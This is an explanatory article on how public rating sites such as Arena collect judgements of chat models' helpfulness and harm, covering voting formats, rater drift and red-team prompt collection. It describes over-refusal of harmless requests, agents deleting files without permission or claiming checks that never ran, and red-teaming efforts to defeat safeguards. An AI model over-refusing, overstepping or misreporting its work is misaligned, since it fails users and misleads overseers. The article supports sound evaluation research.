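# Crowdsourced Safety Feedback on Chat Models: How Public Rating Websites Collect and Use Judgements of Helpfulness and Harm

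## What a public rating website is and how a visit works

A public rating website lets anyone ask a chat model a question, read one or more answers and judge them. (A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT, that replies to typed messages in ordinary language.) The visitors are volunteers and usually bring their own questions. The site adds up their judgements to compare the models, and may pass some of the feedback on to the companies that build them. The best-known site is Arena, which began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA.

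Most of these judgements record which answer somebody liked better. Whether they can also show which answers are safe depends on details of the visit that are easy to overlook.

### A visit to Arena

The standard way to vote is Battle Mode. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor starts a battle by typing a prompt (the question or instruction for the model) into a text box. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers without names. The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt.

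*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the site, describes four ways to vote: for one answer, for the other, "tie," or "both are bad." The first three only compare the answers. "Both are bad" is the only vote in a battle that gives an absolute rating, a judgement of an answer in its own right, because the visitor is judging the answers by their own standard. Visitors who can't decide may keep chatting with the same two models until they prefer one. Few seem to do this, since conversations in the paper's data averaged 1.3 turns.

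The site hides the models' names so that brand loyalty doesn't influence the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI," because those would reveal a model's identity.

Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them side by side, or chat with a single model without voting. Side-by-side votes don't count toward the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of single-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and votes from these battles have counted toward the leaderboard since 12 May. Visitors can skip the vote in these battles, but Arena discards skips and counts only votes that clearly prefer one answer.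 A visitor who skips because both answers seemed dangerous therefore has no effect on the ranking.

The votes are used to rank models on a public leaderboard. On 22 November 2026, the text chat leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points, seven ahead of another Google model (Arena, 2026). Arena calculates these Bradley-Terry scores so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. The heading above the list is about which model is best at "everyday chat."

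### One question about a fever

Suppose a parent types, "My four-year-old has a fever. How much children's paracetamol can I give, and how often?" One model gives a dose in millilitres, the time to wait between doses and a daily maximum. The other replies that it can't give medical advice and suggests calling a pharmacist.

The first answer is clearly more helpful, meaning that it better does what the user asked. Harm, the damage an answer could do to the user or somebody else, is harder to judge here. Paracetamol syrup comes in more than one strength. If the first model has assumed the weak syrup and the parent has the strong one, the child gets about twice the intended dose. The answer is still fluent and specific, and nothing in it looks wrong, so it still reads as the more useful of the two and the parent will probably vote for it.

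Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a random sample of 160 battles again, blind, using a search engine to check the facts for three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Much of the disagreement among the students came from prompts with no single right answer. The researchers concluded that the extra disagreement between students and voters came mostly from voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. That much noise is tolerable when ranking models on general quality, but missing a factual error is a serious problem when the answer gives a medicine dose.

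The second answer is a refusal: the model declines the request. The refusal is ethical if the stated reason is the risk of harm, and technical if the stated reason is that the model has no access to the child's weight or medical records. It is also an over-refusal, because the parent's question was harmless (the answer is in the leaflet in the box). OpenAI (2022) acknowledged this fault on the day it introduced ChatGPT, writing that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

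A visitor might instead ask how many tablets it would take to kill a person, and get a number from one model and a refusal from the other. The refusal is the better answer by almost any standard of safety, but the visitor who wanted the number votes on which answer is better.

Developers can also use votes like these to train a preference model, a second program that predicts which of several answers people would choose. When they use its predictions to steer the training of a chat model, they call it a reward model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, though with its own trainers in place of volunteers. The trainers ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI built reward models from the rankings and adjusted ChatGPT towards answers that scored well. This training also passed on the trainers' preferences. In its post, OpenAI called ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and blamed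 this partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. If enough parents vote for an answer that confidently gives a number over one that suggests phoning the pharmacist, a preference model will learn that preference as well, whether or not the number is right.

### Votes, flags and attacks

A battle shows only whether one answer was better or worse than another, not whether either was dangerous. Other sites collect judgements of one answer at a time. Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public web page in 2022, could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how they could specify a reason for a thumbs down. Such a flag can identify the harm, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it. The parent with the wrong dose wouldn't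 have flagged the answer either, so a missing flag doesn't show that an answer was safe.

In red teaming, by contrast, participants deliberately try to make a model produce something harmful, often in an organised competition, to find its weaknesses before somebody with worse intentions does. The attacks that work are good evidence of what a determined person can get out of a model, such as the lethal number of tablets, but they don't reliably show how often an ordinary parent asking about a dose gets a bad answer.

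Red teaming and flagging can overlap. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. That sounds like red teaming, but the company said it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions," which is closer to asking users for flags.

### From chatbot demos to Arena

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives Meta's reasons for asking the public to rate answers when companies can pay people to do it. Paid raters cost too much to use at a very large scale, and they work on whatever their instructions describe, which may not be what real users want. A public demo gets real users with real questions. The team also warned that such users may not care enough to give decent feedback, and that some will be hostile. They cited Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post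 abuse in 2016. BlenderBot 3 opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. ChatGPT followed in November as a free "research preview," with a request that users report problematic answers.

Each of these demos gathered feedback on one developer's system, whereas Chatbot Arena, which opened on 24 April 2023, compared models from different developers. In the launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained that people should compare answers to open-ended questions because programs have trouble grading them. In the first week, users cast 4,700 votes on nine openly available models. Vicuna ranked first and StableLM last. The same group had built Vicuna, which was one more reason to hide the models' names from voters.

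StableLM is still last on the leaderboard of November 2026, in 427th place out of 427. The nine models from that first week are in almost the same order as they were then; only Alpaca and the OpenAssistant model have swapped. The early votes presumably still count towards the scores, so this isn't an independent check. Even so, it suggests that the votes measure something fairly stable, though it doesn't show how that relates to safety.

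The site grew modestly at first, then rapidly after April 2025. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena announced its three-millionth vote in April 2025, the month the project became a company. LMArena (2026) reported more than 5 million monthly users across 150 countries in January 2026. In June the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. By October the company was reporting tens of millions of visitors a month, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

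Those totals amount to only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This is partly because most single-model chats don't ask for a vote, but plenty of people must also read two answers and leave without voting. The text leaderboard uses about 9 million votes, a small part of the total. Much of the rest must come from the site's other contests. By November 2026, Arena (2026) offered a range of contests, including text, web search, documents, web design, image editing and video.

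The menu also has a section for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file system. One entry there, the Alignment Index, is fairly directly about safety. Arena introduced it on 8 October 2026, and it compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions on failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that never took place. Arena builds the index from records of what the agents did, not from battles. The nearest equivalent for chat is a factuality adjustment from July 2026, which might catch an incorrect dose of paracetamol but has no bearing on whether a model should tell a user the lethal dose.

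### What the 2024 paper left out

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged the two limits of their votes that matter most here. They expected their users to "primarily consist of LLM hobbyists and researchers" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chat model). They also wrote that their study concentrated on helpfulness and "overlooks" the models' safety.

The researchers' remark about users was a guess, as they hadn't surveyed anyone. The site has grown enormously since, and Arena's FAQ now lists students, developers and "everyday users" alongside the enthusiasts, but doesn't give numbers for each group. The 2024 description may therefore be out of date. This matters because a hobbyist who types in the fever question to compare models doesn't have a sick child to treat, and may enjoy the detailed answer without wondering about the strength of the syrup.

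The admitted weakness on safety is more fundamental, because changing who votes would not fix it. Visitors who spot a dangerous answer can vote against it, and some surely do. But the site asks for one overall preference, which combines any concern about harm with accuracy, tone, length, layout and willingness to answer. Nobody can separate that concern from the other factors afterwards. Chiang and colleagues wrote that safety needed its own "parallel mechanism".

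They kept the question simple because they saw little hope of getting so many strangers to apply the same grading rules, whereas almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. A site that asks about harm directly loses that advantage, because its voters may not agree on what harm is.

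## Choosing the question and the rating scale

A site can collect its voters' views on harm in several ways. It can keep the single vote for the better answer and hope that the vote reflects concerns about harm. It can ask which of two answers is more harmful, or ask for separate ratings of helpfulness and harm. Or it can give voters a list of labels such as "hate speech" and ask which apply. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly with paid raters, and small differences in wording changed what the results meant.

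### Which answer is more harmful?

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its chat models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic instructed them to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things." After every message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers let the workers decide what "harmful" meant because they thought the idea too complex and subjective to define.

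The workers attacking the model saw two answers to each message, which gave them two chances to get a harmful one. Each time they picked an answer, they also produced a pair that the researchers could use to train a preference model for harm. At the end of the conversation, the workers answered a different question, rating from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad.

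To see whether other people agreed with those success ratings, the team took 1,000 of the 38,961 conversations and had three reviewers read each one. Agreement among the reviewers and the worker who had made the attack was low. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the scale into success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The five-point scale was evidently part of the problem, since people who agree that an attack worked may still differ over whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

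Pairwise choices weren't obviously better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a related task at Anthropic in which workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. On about 320 comparisons from the combined helpfulness and harm data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Because the figure covers both kinds of comparison, it doesn't show which question people found harder.

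Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers to rate directly how harmful the answers were and how easily somebody could act on them. They saw no clear signal and left the results out. This comes from one remark in a footnote, so it's weak evidence against harm scales, but it's relevant to anyone planning to use one.

The success ratings and the "more harmful" picks led to different conclusions about the models. According to the workers' ratings, bigger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. According to the scores of the preference model, which had learned from the picks, the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got bigger. These scores slightly overstate how hard those models were to attack, because Anthropic had trained them to score well on the preference model.

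It also mattered whether the question asked for the more or the less harmful answer. Bai and colleagues report that in early versions, some workers got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke the model into harm and then pick the *least* harmful answer. Asking for the more harmful answer fits the task of provoking harm better. But each conversation then continued from the worse answer, so the data rarely showed how to handle a dangerous request well once the conversation was under way. Visitors to a public site who bring ordinary questions aren't trying to provoke anything, so a site could probably ask them for the safer answer without confusing them.

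Either wording also forces a comparison, which is a more serious problem for a public site. A voter who sees two good answers about a child's fever and is asked which is more harmful has to choose one, even though neither is harmful. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they held each preference, and Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest ones. This removes some of these near-ties, but it doesn't help when both answers are dangerous.

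### What a list of labels leaves out

A site can define "harm" by listing specific harms. OpenAssistant, a project that built an open collection of assistant-style conversations, did this in 2023. Volunteers wrote most of the messages, including the assistant's, and other volunteers labelled them. The labellers used yes-or-no tags for things like hate speech, sexual content and personal information, and five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reprints the guidelines in full.

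One of the scales ran from "violent" to "harmless." Under the guidelines, volunteers were to consider only whether the message described explicit violent acts and whether it glorified, encouraged or downplayed violence. A volunteer who followed them would have to mark as harmless both the answer that assumed the wrong strength of paracetamol syrup and instructions for emptying a stranger's bank account, because neither contains violence. Kilcher and colleagues call the scale "harmlessness" in one part of their paper and "Violence" in another, and only "Violence" is accurate.

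For prompts, the guidelines defined the tag "not appropriate" as "missing a clear request," which concerns usefulness. Yet the researchers counted it among their three labels for toxicity when they compared the volunteers' work with Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. Volunteers who skipped the explanation presumably used the tag in its everyday sense, so the ratings may well mix the two meanings. The hate speech tag referred to groups protected by the law of Germany, Britain, the United States or the volunteer's own country, so two volunteers in different countries could both follow the rule correctly and still disagree.

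On 115,153 messages, each of the three human labels correlated with at least one of Detoxify's categories. This is a reasonable check on labels for offensive language, but it can't detect errors such as wrong doses. The researchers ran into this limit when they compared messages that moderators had deleted with those they had kept. The deleted messages scored higher for toxicity, but their average was still low, and some may have been deleted for bad facts or bad grammar.

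The guidelines did cover the paracetamol problem in their instructions for ranking replies. Volunteers had to put accuracy and helpfulness first, mark down any reply without adequate warnings, and rank an honest "I don't know" below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. The cautious model therefore ranks above the one that gives the wrong dose, provided the volunteer notices the error.

Longer lists help only to a limited extent. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic tags, drawn partly from published lists of harms and from content moderation rules, and reviewers still often chose "Other".

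### Two votes of 60 to 40

Suppose 100 people vote on each of two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the user asked how to read a partner's private messages without the partner noticing. Answer A gives steps that work, and answer B declines and suggests talking to the partner. In the second pair, the user asked what to pack for a weekend camping trip. Answer A is a tidy checklist, and answer B is a rambling paragraph. Both votes go 60 to 40 for A.

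Now suppose the site had also asked, about each answer separately, "Could this answer cause harm?"

| Request | Prefer A | Prefer B | Say A could cause harm | Say B could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 60 | 40 | 70 | 5 |
| Camping | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

An overall vote records only the two "prefer" columns, which are identical for both cases. Anyone calculating scores from them would treat the two results as the same, although the harm columns show that most voters saw harm in one winner and nobody saw any in the other. Of 100 people, 60 preferred the snooping instructions and 70 thought them harmful, so at least 30 must have done both. Those 30 weren't necessarily careless, since the site had asked them which answer was better.

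The extra question works because it covers one answer at a time. If the site had asked which answer was *more* harmful, people voting on the camping answers would also have had to pick one, and their choices would have been meaningless. Even a lopsided vote on the private messages wouldn't show much about how harmful the worse answer was, because voters might agree just as firmly about an answer only slightly worse than its rival.

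Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Instruct*, made a similar complaint about Arena's single vote. They wrote that GPT-4's score on the site showed that people preferred it to a weaker model, but not whether it made things up 1% or 50% of the time. So they had raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria: helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. GPT-4 scored highest overall, with its main strengths in helpfulness and completeness. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 scored highest for harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin.

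Two sets of crowdworkers and two AI models scored the answers. Across all the criteria, the correlation between any two of these four was between 0.48 and 0.72 (1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly). Of the five criteria, they disagreed most about conciseness and understandability, not harmlessness. This is more encouraging than Anthropic's experience, though the statistics aren't comparable and most of the prompts weren't attacks. The written description of every score, and the guidelines and graded examples given to the human raters, may also have helped.

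Zhang and colleagues recruited raters on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and kept only those who, on a test, came within one point of the researchers' own scores more than 85% of the time. They paid $0.76, before fees, for two people to rate one answer. A public site could write equally clear descriptions for free, but it would lose a lot of visitors if it made them take a test first.

### Mixing comparisons with ratings

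In a study at OpenAI, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had reviewers compare answers for helpfulness and rate them for harm. The researchers wanted to know whether a model should refuse risky requests outright or give whatever help it safely can. Reviewers saw two answers to each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour, without the models' names, and three to five people judged each pair.

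The reviewers answered three questions. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), with "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe" in between. They said which answer was more helpful, or called it a tie. Then they chose the answer that better balanced helping the user with not facilitating harm. OpenAI defined safety narrowly as the risk of enabling harm, so an answer didn't count as unsafe just for being offensive. It didn't show the reviewers its content policy, because it wanted their independent view.

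In the comparison of released models, reviewers put 90% of answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which gives partial help, on the safe side of the scale, compared with 85% for the older o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. Results were similar for two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers rated 90% of the partial-help model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other more helpful in 30%. Reviewers also preferred the partial-help models overall.

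The balance question is close to Arena's, but it also prompts reviewers to consider harm. If OpenAI had asked only that question, it would have learned that reviewers preferred GPT-5 Thinking, but not that they still rated about one in ten of its answers unsafe or borderline unsafe, or that the share they rated plainly unsafe was half that of o3. It also couldn't have told whether reviewers preferred the model for its safety or, as the size of the helpfulness gap suggests, mostly for its helpfulness.

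OpenAI separated the two kinds of judgement more sharply in a project called CoVal. About 1,000 paid participants worked through prompts on contentious subjects, each with four candidate answers. They first flagged any answer they considered unacceptable and explained why. Then they ranked all four by personal preference, and again by what would be best for the world.

With this order, a response can rank first even if nobody should publish it. One participant flagged all four versions of a scene for a dating game because each repeated an ethnic slur, but still ranked them, putting first the version in which other characters objected. The ranking alone would not show that the winner had been flagged.

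Participants flagged at least one answer as unacceptable in about 27% of the 18,384 assessments. These flags cover more than harm, because OpenAI had told participants that "unacceptable" included very poor quality as well as safety problems. When a user asked whether people should stop eating beef, nine of 14 participants flagged the answer that people should definitely stop, mostly objecting that it pushed an opinion. One of the nine then ranked it second best for the world. Arena's "both are bad" vote is ambiguous in the same way, and no written explanation accompanies it.

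### Raters who get harder to please

The private standard a person uses to give an absolute rating can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this happening on Arena. They studied 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). If verdicts on a fixed pair change, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or how the models and the site are run.

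In one model of voting, the voter sees a certain quality in each answer, *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold *r*. If even the better answer falls short (max(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>) < *r*), the voter chooses "both are bad." When the voter picks a winner, it is the answer with the higher perceived quality.

Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 and the other 4. With a threshold of 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both but still thinks the first is better by the same margin. Stricter voters can therefore reject more answers without changing their minds about which model is better. A higher threshold also changes which battles end with a winner, so the ranking might still shift, and Chen and colleagues had to check whether it did.

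For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, and the share of ties hardly changed.

The ranking held steady in 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes. From January to August, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that pick a winner) had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. In early 2023, when few people were voting on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points, and then partly recovered. The evidence that comparisons are stable is therefore good for the eight months of 2024 but weaker for 2023.

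Harder prompts do not seem to explain all of the growth in rejections. The rise was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, difficulty and length, and 1.30 points on easy, single-turn English prompts. It was 1.03 points when they looked only within the short periods between changes to Arena's voting page.

Another possibility is that fussier people had joined the site. To test this, Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by a scrambled form of their network address. Among the 24,508 voters who appeared over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. A tighter test, which compared the same voter on the same pair of models more than a month apart, gave 2.30 points a month, though from only 11,642 votes. A household or office can share an address, so this isn't quite the same as following a person, but it's hard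 to see how shared addresses alone would produce a steady rise.

Later newcomers were harsher too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models, so they must have brought their expectations from elsewhere. But seeing an especially strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the standard seems to rise slowly with experience.

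Without this kind of analysis, someone who took the site's rejection rate as a measure of quality would wrongly conclude that chat models made no progress between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end, yet an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

Chen and colleagues also used the fixed models to correct for voters becoming harsher. For each model, they set aside every pair that included it, used the remaining fixed pairs to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, and subtracted that amount from the rejections on the model's own pairs. For example, if rejections of a model rose by ten points and rejections of all the other pairs rose by nine, the corrected rise would be one point. Across 18 models, the correction cut the average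 rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Because they estimated each model's correction without using its own votes, the result is good evidence that the drift was common to all the models.

### Harm labels from different years

None of this measured harm. The voting log that Chen and colleagues used contains no prompts or answers, and people reject answers for many reasons, most of which probably have nothing to do with safety. Applying the result to harm labels is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a rater who calls an answer harmful is also relying on a private standard. A "harmful" label from 2023 may not mean the same as one from 2026, even if the same person gave both.

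The direction of any drift is harder to guess for harm than for quality. Raters may have become stricter about answers to distressed users after reading about chatbots and suicide, and they may have become more lenient about answers on drugs as they got used to frank ones. If both happened, a single correction for "harm" would be wrong in both areas.

A company that pools harm labels from several years might therefore be mixing different standards, and a site that reports a fall in harmful answers from 6% to 4% might be measuring a change in its raters. The obvious remedy is to keep a set of old answers and have each year's raters label them again. Chen and colleagues suggest saved prompts and answers as a stricter reference than fixed models, which still receive new prompts. This seems close to essential for harm, because so much depends on what the user asked. The arithmetic would also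 need to change, because subtracting a couple of percentage points works when the rate is 17% but gives a negative number for a harm that raters see in 1% of answers.

Some drift is also worth keeping. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their threshold or just looked more closely and found more faults. Looking more closely usually improves judgements of harm. If raters have learned to check which strength of syrup an answer assumes, their newer labels are better than the old ones, and correcting them back to the 2023 standard would lose that improvement. The researchers advise reporting a fixed-standard figure alongside the current one.

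By the same reasoning, judgements of which answer is more harmful should be steadier over time, at least when both answers carry the same kind of risk. If one answer insults the user and the other gives a wrong dose, the choice depends on how the rater weighs insults against wrong doses, and that could change too.

### Choosing a format for volunteers

The most informative formats probably take too much effort for a public site. Voting on Arena takes one click, and most conversations there still end without a vote. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang and colleagues assumed that rating one answer on five criteria would take about a minute. CoVal's tasks, in which participants wrote explanations and some of their own grading criteria, took a median of about 22 minutes.

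Comparisons take little effort per vote, but a site may need many of them. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared absolute scores with pairwise comparisons on simulated and real data, and found that pairwise comparisons took longer to give stable results when ties were common. When raters are asked which of two answers to an everyday prompt is more harmful, most votes should be ties, because usually neither answer is harmful.

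They also found that absolute scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underrate strong models that made rare, serious errors. This is a fault when ranking general quality, but in a safety ranking, an otherwise excellent model that occasionally recommends a lethal dose probably should lose marks.

| Question | Effort | Clarity | Stability over time | Can a voter say that neither answer is safe? |
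|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? | One click | Easy to answer, but mixes harm with everything else | Steady on Arena in 2024 | No; "both are bad" comes closest, without a reason |
| Which answer is more harmful? | One click, after reading for harm | Depends on the voter's idea of harm; awkward if both are harmless | Probably steadier than ratings, but untested | No |
| How helpful and how harmful is each answer? | Several clicks | Good if the site describes each point on the scale | Likely to drift without fixed reference answers | Yes |
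| Which of these labels apply? | A pass down the list for each answer | Good for the harms on the list | Likely to drift, perhaps less with tight definitions | Only for the harms on the list |

Chen and colleagues recommend making voters choose one answer and then asking separately whether each answer is acceptable. A site interested in safety could keep its usual vote and replace the acceptability question with a narrower one, "Could this answer cause harm?" If the two extra clicks deter too many voters, the site could ask only a random fraction of them the harm question and still estimate how often voters see harm in the winning answers.

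A question about harm would need the choices "yes," "no" and "can't tell," because an empty tick-box could mean that the voter saw no harm or never looked. "Can't tell" would often be the honest answer. Ganguli and colleagues admitted they didn't know whether their workers had the expertise to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and visitors to a public site are no more likely to have it.

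## Getting prompts that test safety, and handling the harmful text they produce

Asking raters about harm is only useful if some of the answers they see could do harm, and most prompts on a general site are too innocent to produce such answers. In the Chatbot Arena data up to January 2024, an automatic filter from OpenAI flagged about 3% of users' requests as unsafe. Chiang and colleagues ran the filter to prevent misuse, and don't say whether votes on the flagged requests counted towards the ranking.

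If those votes counted, about 30 of 1,000 votes on a pair of models would concern flagged prompts. That is too few to tell two similar models apart, and the other 970 would outweigh them in the overall score. If the site discarded the 30, the ranking would include no votes on the prompts most obviously relevant to safety.

### How rare the risky prompts are

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a larger sample from the same site, with a breakdown by subject. It contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023, including chats with a single model as well as battles. The filter flagged about 5% of them. Risky prompts weren't necessarily more common than in the other data, because the researchers counted a conversation if the filter flagged any message in it, including the model's own.

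| What the filter flagged | Conversations in the million | Expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 54,427 | 54 |
| Sexual content | 33,968 | 34 |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 21 |
| Violence | 9,499 | 9 |
| Hate | 3,591 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 863 | 1 |

A conversation can fall into several of the five categories, but none of them covers wrong doses, fraud or reading a partner's messages. In 1,000 battles between two models, there might be only one about self-harm, where a bad answer could lead to someone's death.

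The share also varied a lot between models. Users wrote something the filter flagged in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an openly available model, but in only 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. Visitors could choose their model on part of the site, and most of the flagged text that Vicuna-33B produced was sexual, so the most likely explanation is that people chose it to get sexual content. Repeated prompts may also have raised the share, since the researchers didn't remove duplicates. Anyone who collects risky prompts from such a log will get a lot of sexual role-play and very little about medicines.

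OpenAI's filter also missed most of what people considered toxic. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) took a random sample of opening messages to the public Vicuna demo and labelled them with the help of a program that set aside the plainly harmless ones. Of 10,166 messages, they judged 7.10% toxic and classed 1.75% as deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. OpenAI's filter caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in their test, although 84.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. At those rates, if 71 of 1,000 messages were toxic, the filter would flag about ten messages, eight of them correctly.

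Arena's 3% is therefore probably an undercount, but multiplying it by seven would be wrong because the users were different and OpenAI updated its filter during 2023.

Looking only at risky prompts would also miss harmful answers to innocent ones. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares the severity of prompts and answers in four categories of harmful content. In the main data, 40 answers were more harmful than the prompts that led to them, and 32 of those prompts (80%) had shown no sign of harm. Of the answers to those 32 prompts, 29 were at the lowest harmful level. Every answer that reached level 3 followed a prompt that already showed some risk. An answer has the most room to be worse than its prompt when the prompt scores zero, so the 80% figure partly reflects how the paper defines the comparison. Still, a site that discarded unflagged prompts would lose many mild failures,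 as well as the fever question, which contains nothing for a content filter to flag.

### Reusing requests from real conversations

One way around the shortage is to search a large log for risky requests and give each one to every model. Zheng and colleagues tried this with 50 conversations. For each of ten models, they chose the five most effective attempts to defeat its safeguards. The filter flagged 16% of Llama 2's answers and 74% of Alpaca's.

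In December 2026, Arena did something similar for agents on a much larger scale, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. They involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 models with published weights, in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Other AI models graded the roughly 55,000 runs. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, with a range from 3.6% to 44.2%.

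The 735 requests make up 0.4% of the conversations. Arena chose them for a test, and nothing suggests that it tried to count every risky request in the log, so the 0.4% is not an update of the earlier 3% figure.

Reusing requests from real people provides enough test prompts and keeps them realistic. It also allows testers to run each request several times. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs, the average failure rate rose from 15% to 28.8%. A visitor to a battle sees only one answer from each model, and may well get a safe one where the next visitor gets a dangerous one.

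Nobody in the sealed environment rephrases the request or reacts to a refusal, a limit that Arena acknowledges. Volunteers don't vote either. AI graders judge how the models behave, so the public contributes only the questions.

Reused attacks can also be unfair, because someone who refines a prompt against one model tailors it to that model's weaknesses. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, tried to avoid this in a safety test by having its red teamers write 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without any particular model in mind. A colleague who had seen none of the models' answers then chose which prompts to keep.

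### Ready-made prompts for visitors to judge

A site can instead supply the prompts itself and have users only vote. On The Safety Arena (TSArena), users see two unnamed models' answers to the same adversarial prompt and vote for the model that handled it better. Its 12 categories include self-harm, medical misinformation, financial fraud and privacy, so it covers several subjects that the 2023 filter did not.

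Every vote on TSArena concerns safety, but the site had only 500 battles when its makers introduced it, or about 42 per category. The models came from at least six developers, which makes at least 15 possible pairs and so fewer than three battles per pair in each category. The makers acknowledged that the samples were small and that they had no expert reviewers. They also suspected that voters might reward a confident-sounding refusal over a more thoughtful answer. The site's design is useful to study, but with those numbers it can't yet support a ranking of models by category.

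The loss of realism here comes mostly from the voters, who judge answers to questions they did not ask. A TSArena visitor does not need the answer in the way a parent with a feverish child does. Visitors who know that the subject is safety may also prefer refusals that would frustrate them if they were using a chatbot for themselves. The people who write the prompts also determine which dangers the site can find.

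*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate site, also called Safety Arena, where visitors type a prompt on a subject of their choice and rate two unnamed models on both helpfulness and safety. They can also apply one of 12 ready-made changes that make the prompt adversarial, though the altered wording is nothing like what they would normally type. Tutorials explain the risks and how to judge answers. The site also offers AI-assisted analysis of the answers, which may help visitors spot errors such as a wrong dose. If many visitors rely on it, however, their ratings will partly reflect the AI's analysis instead of their own judgement. At launch the site had too few ratings for Li and colleagues to include them in their ranking.

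### Making a game of it

RedTeam Arena relied on competition to attract players. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, built it in 2024 with a community of people who enjoy defeating models' safeguards. In its first game, Bad Words, players had to talk a model into saying a given word. According to LMSYS's launch post, *RedTeam Arena*, thousands of people took part.

In a game like this, a model may lose often because it is weak, because its opponents are good or because the target words are easy. LMSYS separated these by giving a score to each player (*p*), model (*m*) and prompt (*q*), and estimating the player's chance of winning as

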